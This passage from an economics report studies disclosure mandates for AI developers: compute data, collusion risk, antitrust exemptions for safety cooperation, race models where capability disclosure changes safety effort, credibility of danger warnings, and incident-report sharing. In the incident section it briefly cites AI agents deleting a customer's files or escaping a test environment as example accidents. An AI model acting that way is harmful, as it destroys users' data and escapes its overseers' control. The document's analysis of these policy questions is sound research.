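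Whether AI developers compete on quantity or price also depends on their chips. A developer whose data centres are full cannot serve more customers by cutting its price, so its capacity largely determines how much it sells. A developer with idle machines can win customers by cutting its price, so the results for price competition fit it better. Either case could apply to the same developer in different years. Figures on training runs also give some indication of how capable a coming model will be, and they may affect how much rivals spend on safety.

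### Capacity as a deterrent

Richter assumes that firms have fixed capacity, but a developer that chooses its capacity may build more if rivals can see how much it builds. Suppose the price is $120 - q_1 - q_2$ and running costs are zero. If two firms choose their quantities without seeing each other's decisions, each produces 40 and earns 1,600. If one firm can first commit publicly to 60, its rival's best response is 30, so the first firm earns 1,800 and the rival 900. Customers' gains rise from 3,200 to 4,050 because total output is higher.

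Customers do worse if the rival stays out altogether. Suppose it must spend 1,000 to enter the market.

| | Leader's profit | Rival's profit after entry cost | Customers' gains | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's capacity hidden, rival enters | 1,600 | 600 | 3,200 | 5,400 |
| Leader's capacity visible, rival stays out | 3,600 | 0 | 1,800 | 5,400 |

The leader gains 2,000, entirely at the expense of its rival and the customers. Total welfare stays the same only because the rival saves its entry cost. With an entry cost between 900 and 1,000, total welfare would fall.

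The deterrent works only if the leader would still run all its machines after the rival entered. If it could cut back to 40, the rival would enter and earn 600. A long contract that the leader must pay for either way makes the commitment more believable.

A leader that benefits when rivals see its compute capacity has reason to announce that capacity without any mandate, and to exaggerate it. Vives (2006), in *Information Sharing*, notes that others can typically verify figures on past conduct but not statements about planned capacity. Mandatory audited disclosure could therefore help a leader deter rivals by proving that its machines exist, or encourage entry by showing that an announced data centre was never built.

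Industry totals can also attract investment. The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a background note for competition authorities, says that companies may delay costly investments when future demand is uncertain. Aggregated data on demand or on how much of the industry's capacity is in use can reduce that uncertainty. A new AI developer could use such totals to judge whether the market had room for it, without seeing any competitor's plans.

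### How shared figures can support collusion

All the results so far assume that firms keep competing after they share information, but the shared figures can also help them stop competing. According to the OECD, companies that want to coordinate must reach a common understanding, detect anyone who departs from it, and credibly punish those who do. Information about rivals can help with each step.

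In the market with a price of $120 - q_1 - q_2$ and no entry cost, two firms that compete each year earn 1,600 each. If they agree to produce only 30 each, they earn 1,800 each, and customers lose 1,400 a year. Each is tempted to cheat by producing 45, which earns it 2,025 until the other notices. A low price alone may not reveal the cheating, since weak demand can also lower the price.

Suppose firms return to competition for good once cheating on their agreement comes to light, and each values profit next year at 80% of the same profit this year. The agreement holds if output figures expose cheating within two years, because cheating is then unprofitable, but it collapses if they take three. Recent figures on each AI developer's computing capacity and use could serve the same purpose by showing who had expanded beyond an agreed limit.

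Real cartels make an effort to collect such figures. The Swedish Competition Authority's *The Pros and Cons of Information Sharing* (2006) includes a study by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow of 41 international cartels that the EU had fined. In many of them, senior managers met occasionally to agree on terms, while lower-level staff met more often and exchanged written sales figures to check compliance. Some cartels had a trade association or another third party verify the numbers.

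In the same volume, Vives ranks information exchanges by their risk of collusion. He rates private talks about future plans as high risk, along with data on each company's prices and quantities. He rates data on each company's costs and demand as medium risk, and aggregate data as low risk. By this ranking, a developer's planned capacity is among the riskiest information to share privately with competitors, and last year's industry total is among the safest.

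However, totals are not always safe to share. If there are only two firms, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. *Information exchange in cartels* cites a Japanese case about titanium sponge, a raw form of the metal, in which the competition authority banned firms from exchanging even totals for this reason. It also explains how larger groups can use totals to police a cartel. One company's sales may vary widely from year to year, but the industry's total is usually steadier, so an unexpected rise suggests that a firm has cut prices. The OECD warns against assuming that aggregated, old or public information is harmless.

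Detailed compute data is safest to share with a regulator that keeps each company's figures confidential. The regulator can check a developer against a legal threshold without revealing anything to that developer's competitors. If it publishes totals, it should wait until the data is old and combine enough developers that readers cannot work out any one company's figures. However, rivals that learn nothing cannot adjust their output, so any gain in total welfare from that adjustment is lost.

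When information is published rather than exchanged privately between competitors, customers and investors can benefit from it too. The OECD considers efficiency gains more likely when information reaches people outside the competing firms. But a public register of each developer's capacity could help competitors coordinate, even if it was meant to inform customers.

### Antitrust law and safety cooperation

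The OECD reports that several countries now treat such exchanges of information as a possible offence in themselves, while others see them mainly as evidence of a wider cartel. Countries also differ on whether a competition authority must prove that an exchange had harmful effects.

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

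*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies this law to AI developers that want to test each other's models, report incidents to each other or pool computing power for safety work. Felstead thinks most of these projects might well be lawful under the rule of reason, though fear of an investigation may still deter developers from pursuing them.

US antitrust guidelines from 2000 gave some reassurance by creating "safety zones" for collaborations with a combined market share of 20% or less, and for joint research that faced at least three independent competing efforts. The authorities withdrew them in December 2024. Felstead wants a new version that covers AI safety, because he doubts the old limits would have helped the leading developers.

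He also suggests building on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under the act, courts judge joint research by the rule of reason, and participants who notify the authorities are liable only for actual damages instead of three times that amount. The act does not cover exchanges of cost, sales or price figures unless the research reasonably requires them. A developer could probably share test results, but it would have more trouble justifying sharing what each customer pays for computing.

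Felstead's broadest option copies an antitrust exemption that Congress created in 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance intended to prevent, investigate or reduce risks from frontier models. Its draft would still let the authorities ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead thinks the proposal has considerable merit.

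An exemption based on the purpose of an exchange is open to abuse. Two developers could exchange their plans for new data centres, describe them as information about future risks, and use them to avoid competing for the same customers. An order to stop would come after each had learned the other's plans. Felstead himself notes that access to an unreleased model may reveal commercially sensitive information. The old safety zones relied on competitors outside the agreement to limit this kind of harm, but a pact among all the leading AI developers would leave few such competitors.

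A narrower approach might remove much of the fear without an exemption. Developers can already ask the Justice Department to review a proposed project, but the department may decline to say what it would do, and a favourable answer doesn't bind it. Guidelines could give clearer reassurance, but private companies could still sue. A statute would offer better protection. It could list the permitted information, such as test methods and incident reports, and leave out prices, orders and planned capacity.

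Agreements to pause development are the hardest to reconcile with antitrust law, because a pause restricts output. Felstead would amend the research act to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers. Developers would presumably need compute data to check that everyone had stopped, and a cartel would want the same data to enforce limits on output. An independent auditor could receive the data and tell developers only whether anyone had broken the agreement. Even then, as Felstead points out, one company's failed safety test would stop another company's work, and a court might treat that as an illegal restriction.

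A legal duty to pause would avoid this problem, because companies do not violate antitrust rules when they restrict output to comply with the law. The same reasoning should protect a developer that sends a regulator the compute data a law requires. It would not protect two developers that used the required reports as an opportunity to discuss their future capacity.

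## Disclosure of capabilities in a race with safety risks

A developer that learns how many chips a rival has may change how much it sells, and one that learns how good the rival's next model is may also change how long it tests its own. Another month of safety tests could lose the developer its lead if the rival is a few weeks behind, but there is little risk of that if the rival is two years behind. Compulsory disclosure of capabilities could therefore make AI development either safer or more dangerous.

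### When the better performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model of this problem, summarised in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022). Each developer has a capability $x_i$ and chooses a safety level $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Safety work slows it down, so its performance in the race is $x_i - s_i$. The developer with the highest performance wins and builds the technology, which works with probability $s_i$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. In the model, when the developers are bitter enough rivals, a disaster becomes more likely as they learn about one another's capabilities.

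Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend this model. Theirs has two countries, but the mathematics works equally well for two companies. Success is worth 1 to the winner and $1-\eta$ to the loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. The parameter $\eta$, which they call enmity, is the part of the prize that a developer misses if its rival wins. If developer $i$ wins with probability $p_i$, its payoff is

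$$u_i = p_i s_i + (1-\eta)(1-p_i)s_j.$$

Suppose that the better performer always wins, as in the 2016 model, that $\eta = 0.8$, and that both developers know the leader is ahead in capability by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses a safety level of $s$, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety level to just under $s-\Delta$. Its expected payoff would then equal its safety level, compared with $0.2s$ if it stays behind. The laggard gains nothing by overtaking as long as $s$ is at most $\Delta/0.8$, so the leader chooses $\Delta/0.8$ or 1, whichever is lower.

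Now suppose each developer knows only its own capability, and the rival's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. Each then chooses $x_i/1.8$, again up to a maximum of 1. A more capable developer takes more care because it is more likely to be ahead.

The table shows a leader with a capability of 1.35, first against a close rival and then against a distant one.

| Laggard's capability | What each developer knows | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
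|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | Its own capability | 25% | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 1.15 | Both capabilities | 75% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | Its own capability | 25% | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | Both capabilities | 0% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

When developers disclose their capabilities, close rivals take less care over safety and distant ones can take more. The leader and the laggard gain or lose together from disclosure, because the leader wins the race either way and both need the leader to avoid a disaster. By contrast, when Google shares its search data, the recipients gain at Google's expense.

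Before they know how close they are, both developers in this example should prefer secrecy. The next table gives averages over all pairs of capabilities between 0 and 2 and adds a case in which the developers don't even know their own capability.

| What each developer knows | Chance of disaster | Leader's average payoff | Laggard's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 0% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
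| Its own capability | 27% | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Both capabilities | 35% | 0.65 | 0.13 |

Disclosure lowers the risk of disaster for 45% of pairs and raises it for 44%, but the increases are larger. The developers together lose 0.09 on average. If a disaster would also harm the public by 10, the public loses another 0.77 and so bears most of the fall in total welfare.

A regulator that knew both developers' capabilities might try to publish them only when the gap was wide. But if the developers knew this policy, they would infer from the regulator's silence that they were close, and would cut corners anyway.

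### When luck also decides the winner

The 2016 model lets the smallest lead in performance settle the race. Emery and colleagues consider this extreme, since AI developers can improve their models in several ways and cannot be sure which will work. The 2024 version therefore gives the weaker performer a chance too. If $k_i = x_i - s_i$ is developer $i$'s performance, its probability of winning is

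$$p_i = \frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}.$$

The parameter $m$ is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. When $m = 1$, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning. The chance is 65% when $m = 6$ and 88% when $m = 20$. As $m$ grows without limit, the model approaches the 2016 model.

If two developers have equal capabilities and know it, the formulas imply that each chooses a safety level of $2/(m\eta)$, capped at 1. With $\eta = 0.8$, this is 0.5 when $m = 5$ but only 0.05 when $m = 50$. Developers choose more safety when the race is less decisive because reducing safety improves their odds of winning by less.

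The next table compares $m = 5$ with a race that the better performer always wins. Both developers know both capabilities, and the gaps are the same as in the first table.

| Gap in capability | Decisiveness | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Unlimited | 75% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 47% | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | Unlimited | 0% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
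| 0.8 | 5 | 12% | 0.80 | 0.26 |

Luck makes the close race much safer. It makes the uneven race somewhat more dangerous, because the laggard now wins about one time in five and has taken less care. The laggard gains from luck in both races, but the leader gains only in the close one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated the average risk with $\eta = 0.9$ and capabilities between 0 and 1.44. Disclosure made the race safer when decisiveness, $m$, was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6. Their explanation is that rivals who know they have similar capabilities quickly take more care when $m$ falls. Developers who don't know their rival's capability respond more slowly because they expect a wider gap, and a small fall in $m$ barely changes the odds of winning when the gap is wide.

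Disclosure can lower the risk even when decisiveness is high. If the better performer always wins and $\eta = 0.8$, but capabilities only range from 0 to 1, disclosure lowers the risk from 63% to 59%. In this narrow range, developers that know only their own capability already take so little care that disclosure does less harm, and it still lowers the risk for pairs whose capabilities turn out to be far apart.

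The decisiveness of the contest probably affects the level of risk more than disclosure does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that divide their computing power between research and other uses. In its main scenario, the race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Halving the decisiveness lowers that chance to 49%, and doubling it raises the chance to 81%. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents his numbers as illustrations, not estimates.

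Nobody has measured $m$ for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a new field, when researchers are still looking for a workable approach, and high near the end, when more effort reliably brings results. If so, a duty to disclose capabilities could start out useful and become dangerous as the technology matures. A law imposing that duty should at least provide for a review.

They illustrate their results with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the United States believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and rushed to build its own. By 1961, it had 40 such missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, so openness might have prevented the rush. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, however, revealed a close rival and set off the space race. These cases show that countries speed up in response to what they believe about a rival, but provide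 little evidence of how much safety the countries gave up.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a different reason for caution. Pairs of people played rival companies for at least five rounds, choosing between safe and unsafe development, and whoever had taken the most development steps at the end won. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. In the model, a laggard that learns it is far behind has little reason to take risks, because they would hardly improve its chances. If real laggards take risks anyway, disclosure brings less benefit in uneven races than the model predicts.

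### When the loser can also cause a disaster

So far only the winner's system can cause harm. In practice, a developer that comes second may still test and release a dangerous model. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety depend on both developers:

$$\hat{s} = \gamma s_{\text{winner}} + (1-\gamma)s_{\text{loser}}.$$

When $\gamma = 1$, only the winner matters, as before. When $\gamma = 0.5$, both matter equally.

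The formula for developers that know neither capability shows the effect most clearly. With $\eta = 0.9$, capabilities between 0 and 1.44, and a race that the better performer always wins, each chooses a safety level of

$$0.8\,[\gamma + (1-\gamma)(1-\eta)].$$

This is 0.8 when only the winner matters and 0.44 when both matter equally, so the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 56%.

The cause is *moral hazard*, which means taking less care because others bear part of the consequences. A developer bears all the lost speed from its own safety work. But when $\gamma = 0.5$, that work determines only half of the safety of its own victory, and most of the remaining benefit goes to a rival whose success it hardly values. There is a further problem when the developers know their capabilities. The loser's choices now count towards the risk, and the loser is usually the less capable developer, which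 tends to take less care.

In simulations with disclosed capabilities and $m = 5$ or $m = 10$, the risk again rose as the loser's safety mattered more. A disclosure mandate does not remove this cause of risk, because a developer that knows its rival's capability still bears only part of the harm it may cause. A minimum safety standard for every developer would address it directly, if regulators could check that developers met it.

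### Why developers distrust one another's warnings

A developer may also discover evidence that a certain kind of model is dangerous. If it shares the evidence, its rivals may slow down, which improves safety but also benefits the developer. The rivals know this and may suspect that it has exaggerated.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies two laboratories in such a race. Each has a private early warning system and decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory that discloses selectively to make the danger look more severe can undermine trust in all shared evidence.

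Suppose two laboratories both think there is a 20% chance that a new training method is dangerous. One of them runs five tests. Each test has an 80% chance of raising an alarm if the method is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is safe. If the laboratory publishes a single alarm and says nothing about the other tests, its rival's estimate of the danger rises only from 20% to 27%, because even a safe method would produce at least one alarm 67% of the time.

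If the law requires the laboratory to publish all five results, four alarms raise the estimate to 94%, and a single alarm lowers it to 0.4%. Full disclosure therefore makes genuine warnings far more persuasive and weak ones easy to recognize. An honest laboratory also benefits, because without the mandate its rival might suspect that it had picked the four alarms from a much longer series of results.

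The laboratory could still choose tests that are likely to raise an alarm about its rival's models but not its own, and avoid tests whose results it would rather not publish. The law would have to specify in advance which tests developers must run and prevent them from inventing results. According to the conference paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. That may require access to the model, which would also reveal how capable it is. An independent evaluator could check the evidence and confirm the warning without telling the rival anything else about the model.

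Laboratories may not act on a warning of danger even if they all believe it. Suppose a safety project costs a laboratory 10 and prevents a loss of 40 if the danger is real. A laboratory that starts the project alone also loses 20 because its rival gets ahead. It will start alone only if the chance of danger is at least 75%, although 25% would be enough if both started together. A credible warning that the chance is 50% may therefore change nothing. The conference paper finds a similar problem, in which laboratories set their thresholds for action too high because they fear losing their position. A rule that obliges both laboratories to start the project when the estimate passes 25% would solve this problem, but a duty to publish the evidence would not.

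*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is even more pessimistic about winner-take-all races. In its model, a limited disaster that convinces everyone of the danger hardly slows the race, and may even speed it up if developers rate their own chances above their rivals'. The warning is effective only if what developers stand to gain or lose also changes, for example through liability for harm.

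### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

A leader can also use its knowledge to persuade a laggard to stop racing. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), studies a bargain modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The leader keeps sharing some of its older discoveries, and in return the laggard does no research of its own.

In the model, two countries build up knowledge over many periods. Research costs 1 per period and sometimes produces a discovery, but it can also cause an accident that harms both countries. Each discovery has some chance of being the breakthrough that wins the race. Under the bargain, the leader hands over one unit of older, tested knowledge each time it makes a discovery, so the gap stays constant. If either side breaks the bargain, both return to racing permanently.

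The laggard gets new technology without paying for research, but gives up its chance of winning. The leader gives up part of its technological advantage, but is certain to win. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them does research.

Whether the two sides keep the bargain depends on the gap between them. In Stafford and Trager's example, the winner gains 1 in every period after the breakthrough and the loser loses 4.

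| Leader's advantage in discoveries | Would the leader keep the bargain? | Would the laggard keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | No | Yes |

When the gap is 1, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. When it is 3 or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it prefers to keep its discoveries. The leader therefore discloses them to get the laggard to give up only when the gap is 2. With some other parameter values, it does so at several gaps.

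Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to sustain. If losing lowers a developer's payoff by only 1 per period instead of 4, the leader has less to fear from a race and refuses to share at any gap. If ordinary discoveries have low value, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. If their value is very high, the bargain can't be sustained at any gap.

A mandate can create or destroy the conditions for such a bargain. In the example, a leader with an advantage of 3 would not share voluntarily. A law requiring it to share one discovery would reduce the gap to 2, and from then on the bargain would be self-enforcing. But if the gap was already 2, the same law would reduce it to 1, and the laggard would prefer to race. A regulator would need to know the gap quite precisely, and both sides would have reasons to misstate it.

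A duty to share also doesn't secure the laggard's restraint in return unless the law requires that too. A laggard that receives knowledge and keeps racing becomes a closer rival, which can be dangerous in a decisive race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of risky technology, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable holds back from using the technology unless it catches up with the leader. Sharing that helps it catch up could therefore lead it to use the technology.

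The leader could pay the laggard in cash instead of sharing knowledge, but once the laggard has stopped research and fallen far behind, the leader may no longer need to pay. The laggard foresees this and may refuse the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. This advantage matters most between countries, because two companies in the same country can sign a contract for the payments and enforce it in court.

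Between companies, however, the restraint could break antitrust rules against dividing a market. Customers would have one fewer company to choose from, and the model does not account for them.

Stafford and Trager also consider cheating. If the laggard can do research in secret, the bargain can still hold, for example when the breakthrough is far away or accidents are costly. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree on a fixed schedule of transfers. But a leader that has made no discoveries may then be unable to make a scheduled transfer, and the bargain can collapse even though nobody cheated.

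The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers some support for the idea. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet draft, and the final treaty of 1968 promised them civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have acquired nuclear weapons, although about 40 could do so. But Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also helped limit the spread of weapons, and that some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue them.

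### If the developers published everything

Gan examines a more radical form of sharing, in which every laboratory immediately publishes all of its capability findings. This removes the race, because no laboratory can get ahead. It also makes each laboratory consider all the danger its research adds, since each finding speeds up every laboratory.

In his main scenario, three racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research and complete the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months. With immediate publication, they reduce their combined effort to the level they would choose together. The stage then takes 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. After allowing for the delay, each laboratory can expect about 79% of the full value of its stake instead of 24%.

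Gan assumes that all laboratories start level, so none has a lead to lose. If one laboratory in his model were instead a year ahead of two level rivals, it would win the prize with a probability of 55%, and publication would reduce this to one third. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, even this leader gains from publication, because it values survival more than the lost advantage. If the probability is 25%, a rough calculation suggests that the leader has almost nothing to gain and may lose. A leader that doubts the danger would therefore oppose the mandate, and might do so sincerely.

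The result also holds only if laboratories publish all their findings immediately. A delay gives the laboratory that made the discovery a head start, and private research brings back the incentive to race. Gan leaves out foreign rivals and criminals, who would also get the published findings, and customers, who would wait longer for better models.

### Several winners and changing capabilities

Much of the case for secrecy depends on the race having one big prize. In the example with capabilities between 0 and 2, $\eta = 0.8$ meant that the loser missed 80% of the prize. AI developers that sell to different customers may miss much less when a rival gets ahead. If $\eta = 0.2$, disclosure lowers the risk from 12% to 10%, even when the better performer always wins. In this example, disclosure is harmful only when $\eta$ is above about 0.29. Developers may disagree about whether $\eta$ is above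 such a threshold, since one may expect a lasting monopoly and another a crowded market.

The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues also fix each developer's capability and let it choose its safety level only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm does not get ahead of safety knowledge. The firms can race, or they can *pace*, which means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does. Each firm has a reason to pace if it expects its rival to start racing as soon as the rival sees it go faster.

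Secrecy weakens this threat. If a firm's capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them after a fixed delay, a firm that breaks the pace can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh show that at intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough.

In one example, a year of progress at full speed raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Both firms discount future profits at 30% a year, safety advances at half of full speed, and a firm that goes beyond the safe level creates a constant risk of disaster. The formulas then give the following limits.

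| Risk of disaster beyond the safe level | Longest delay at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | None, because the firms race even if they see everything |
| 6% a year | About 11 months |
| 7.5% a year | 2.7 years |
| 9% a year | 6.1 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any delay |

A mandate to reveal internal models promptly could therefore preserve restraint at 6% a year, but would not help at 4% or 12%. Even at 6%, prompt disclosure does not guarantee restraint, because racing is also an equilibrium and both firms will race if each expects the other to.

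This result reverses the advice from the 2016 model because the firms can now respond to each other. Information about a close rival only adds to the temptation to cut corners when each firm chooses once, but when they choose repeatedly, it lets each check that the other is holding back. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for firms that face a high risk of disaster. These firms would stop if their rivals did, but when they cannot observe one another well, each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

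Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model causes no harm before it is deployed, but a developer can lose control of a model during internal tests. They also assume that both firms know how dangerous it is to go beyond the safe level. If one firm puts the risk at 4% a year and the other at 9%, the first will want to race no matter what it can see of its rival's capabilities. Sharing evidence about the danger might settle that disagreement, but disclosing capabilities would not.

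## Incident reports and logs: free-riding and truthful reporting

Evidence of danger often comes from an accident, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files or escaping its test environment. The agent's developer works out the cause and fixes it, but other developers' systems may have the same fault without their knowing. Sharing the explanation with all of them therefore usually raises total welfare.

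Most of the harm from reporting an accident falls on the developer that reports it. Customers may leave, victims may sue, and a detailed log may show rivals how the system works. Once the developer has fixed the fault, it gains little more from reporting. It may even profit from a rival's next accident, since some of the rival's customers will switch to it.

Reports can also leak. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two cases from around 2003 involving CERT, an American centre that collects reports of security flaws. In one, a software company called NGSS cut its ties with CERT because it believed the centre had passed its reports to potential competitors. In the other, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details on a public mailing list.

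Most of the economic research on this problem concerns computer security. From 1998, the US government encouraged industries to set up centres where companies could tell each other about attacks, and economists began to ask whether companies would use them honestly.

### How sharing reduces safety work

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each minimise

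$$x_i + P(x_i,\ \theta_j x_j)\,L_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is what firm $i$ spends on security, $L_i$ is what a breach would cost it, and $P$ is the chance of a breach, which falls as the firm spends more and as it learns about a larger fraction $\theta_j$ of the other firm's work. Gordon and colleagues assume that what a firm learns from the other never makes its own spending more effective. Under that assumption, they prove that compulsory sharing lowers each firm's total cost without raising any firm's security spending.

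For a numerical example, suppose each of two AI developers minimises

$$x_i + 100\,e^{-(x_i + s x_j)}.$$

A failure costs a developer 100, and it can use a share $s$ of the other developer's lessons. A developer stops spending when one more unit would reduce its expected loss by less than one unit. This happens when the chance of failure falls to 1%, which takes a combined effort, $x_i + s x_j$, of 4.61.

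Without sharing, each developer spends 4.61 and has an expected loss of 1. When $s = 0.5$, each spends 3.07 and gets the other 1.54 from its rival's work. Its expected loss is still 1, so its total cost falls from 5.61 to 4.07. Both developers gain, but failures are as likely as before, so the public is no safer.

The next table adds a harm to the public of 900 for each failure. It compares what the developers choose with what a planner would choose for them. All amounts are per developer.

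| Arrangement | Spending | Chance of failure | Developer's total cost | Public's expected loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing, developers decide | 4.61 | 1% | 5.61 | 9.00 | 14.61 |
| Sharing, developers decide | 3.07 | 1% | 4.07 | 9.00 | 13.07 |
| Sharing, planner counts only developers | 3.34 | 0.67% | 4.01 | 6.00 | 10.01 |
| No sharing, planner counts everyone | 6.91 | 0.10% | 7.01 | 0.90 | 7.91 |
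| Sharing, planner counts everyone | 4.88 | 0.07% | 4.94 | 0.60 | 5.54 |

When developers decide for themselves, they spend too little because each ignores how much its work saves the other. Correcting this improves the developers' own result by only 0.06. The harm to the public is much larger, and sharing alone does not address it.

Sharing is more useful when it comes with a safety standard. If regulators could make each developer spend 4.88, as in the last row, each developer's total cost would be 4.94, compared with 5.61 with neither sharing nor a standard. The savings from sharing would exceed the cost of the extra safety work, so the combination would be a Pareto improvement. Without sharing, the best standard would raise each developer's cost to 7.01, so developers would have good reason to oppose it.

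The savings are uneven if one developer has more to lose. Let $x_1^*$ and $x_2^*$ be what the two would spend without sharing. With sharing, as long as both still spend something, the first spends

$$x_1 = \frac{x_1^* - s x_2^*}{1 - s^2}.$$

Suppose a failure would cost the leader 1,000 and the laggard 100. Without sharing, the leader spends 6.91 on safety work and the laggard spends 4.61. When $s = 0.5$, they spend 6.14 and 1.54, so the leader saves 0.77 and the laggard saves 3.07. When $s$ is 2/3 or more, the laggard does no safety work. The leader then gets no lessons in return and saves nothing, so any cost of reporting leaves it worse off than without the mandate.

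Sharing can also lower or raise the chance of failure. In one of Gordon and colleagues' formulas, a firm's chance of a breach is $1/[(x+1)(y+1)]$, where $x$ is the firm's own spending and $y$ is the amount of the other firm's work that it can use. If a breach causes a loss of 100, raising $y$ from 0 to 3 cuts the firm's spending from 9 to 4 and its chance of a breach from 10% to 5%. In another of their formulas, $e^{-x^2-2x}/(y+1)$, with the same loss, raising $y$ from 0 to 1 cuts spending from 1.70 to 1.56 but slightly raises the chance of a breach, from 0.185% to 0.194%.

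The results differ because a firm's own spending reduces risk differently in the two formulas. In the first, early units of spending cut the remaining risk by the largest proportion, so a firm will skip them only if the remaining risk is already low. In the second, later units cut the risk by the largest proportion, so the firm stops spending at a higher level of risk. In the AI example, every unit cuts the risk by the same proportion, and the risk stays at 1%.

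If AI developers take the most effective safety measures first, sharing may well make the public safer. This is more likely if the shared lessons concern faults that a developer would not have found by itself. If the lessons only repeat what its own safety work would have shown, the developer can cut that work and end up no safer, as in the AI example.

In all these formulas, lessons come only from spending on safety. Real incident logs also contain lessons from accidents, so a careless developer may have the most to report. A mandate could then benefit the careful developer more than the careless one.

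### Why each developer prefers to withhold

Gordon and colleagues find that firms would not share voluntarily, even though reporting costs nothing in this model. If both AI developers share at $s = 0.5$ and one announces that it will stop, its rival can no longer use its lessons and spends 4.61 instead of 3.07. The developer that stopped still receives half of the rival's work, so its own spending drops to 2.30 and its total cost falls from 4.07 to 3.30. If the rival stops sharing too, each developer's total cost returns to 5.61.

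A mandate that keeps both developers at $s = 0.5$ therefore makes both better off, at least while the burden of reporting is small. In practice, each developer would also lose some reputation or secrecy. If that loss exceeds 1.54 for each of them, the mandate lowers both payoffs. The public gains nothing to offset this, because the chance of failure hasn't changed.

In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified one of the industry centres.

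Gordon and colleagues propose payments as a remedy. The body that runs the sharing scheme charges each firm for the other firms' actual losses. It also pays each firm a fixed amount, equal to the losses the others would expect if everyone shared and spent as a planner would want. In the AI example with $s = 0.5$, each developer would receive 0.67 in advance and pay 100 whenever its rival had a failure. On average, the payments cancel out. But a developer that withheld a lesson would make its rival's failures more likely, which would raise its own expected payment.

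The scheme can also cover harm to the public. A developer would then pay 900 for its own failure, on top of its private loss of 100, and 1,000 for a failure by its rival. Each developer would want the spending in the last row of the table. But a developer might be unable to pay for a very large disaster, and the charge would then be a much weaker deterrent.

The administrator also has to measure losses and know how spending affects risk. Computer breaches happen often enough to give some basis for these estimates, but serious AI accidents may not. If developers report their own losses, one could exaggerate them to increase its rival's bill.

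### When sharing reassures customers

Gordon and colleagues leave out how customers react. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, customers prefer firms with good security, and they trust a firm more when its rival shares lessons with it. Each firm chooses its investment in security, $t_i$, and the fraction of its information to share, $s_i$, and then sets its price, $p_i$. A simple version of the model gives firm $i$ sales of

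$$q_i = a - b_1 p_i + b_2 p_j + t_i - h t_j + d\,t_j s_j - \ell s_i^2.$$

The parameter $b_2$ measures how readily customers switch when the rival raises its price, and $h$ measures how many customers the firm loses to a rival with better security. The term with $d$ represents the reassurance that firm $i$'s customers get from the rival's sharing. The last term is the business firm $i$ loses because its own reports might leak.

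A firm's own sharing thus lowers its sales directly. It can still pay to share, because the reassurance increases demand for the rival's product. The rival then raises its price, which lets the first firm charge more too. If investment is the same for both firms and stays fixed, each shares

$$s = \frac{b_2\, d\, t}{4 b_1 \ell}.$$

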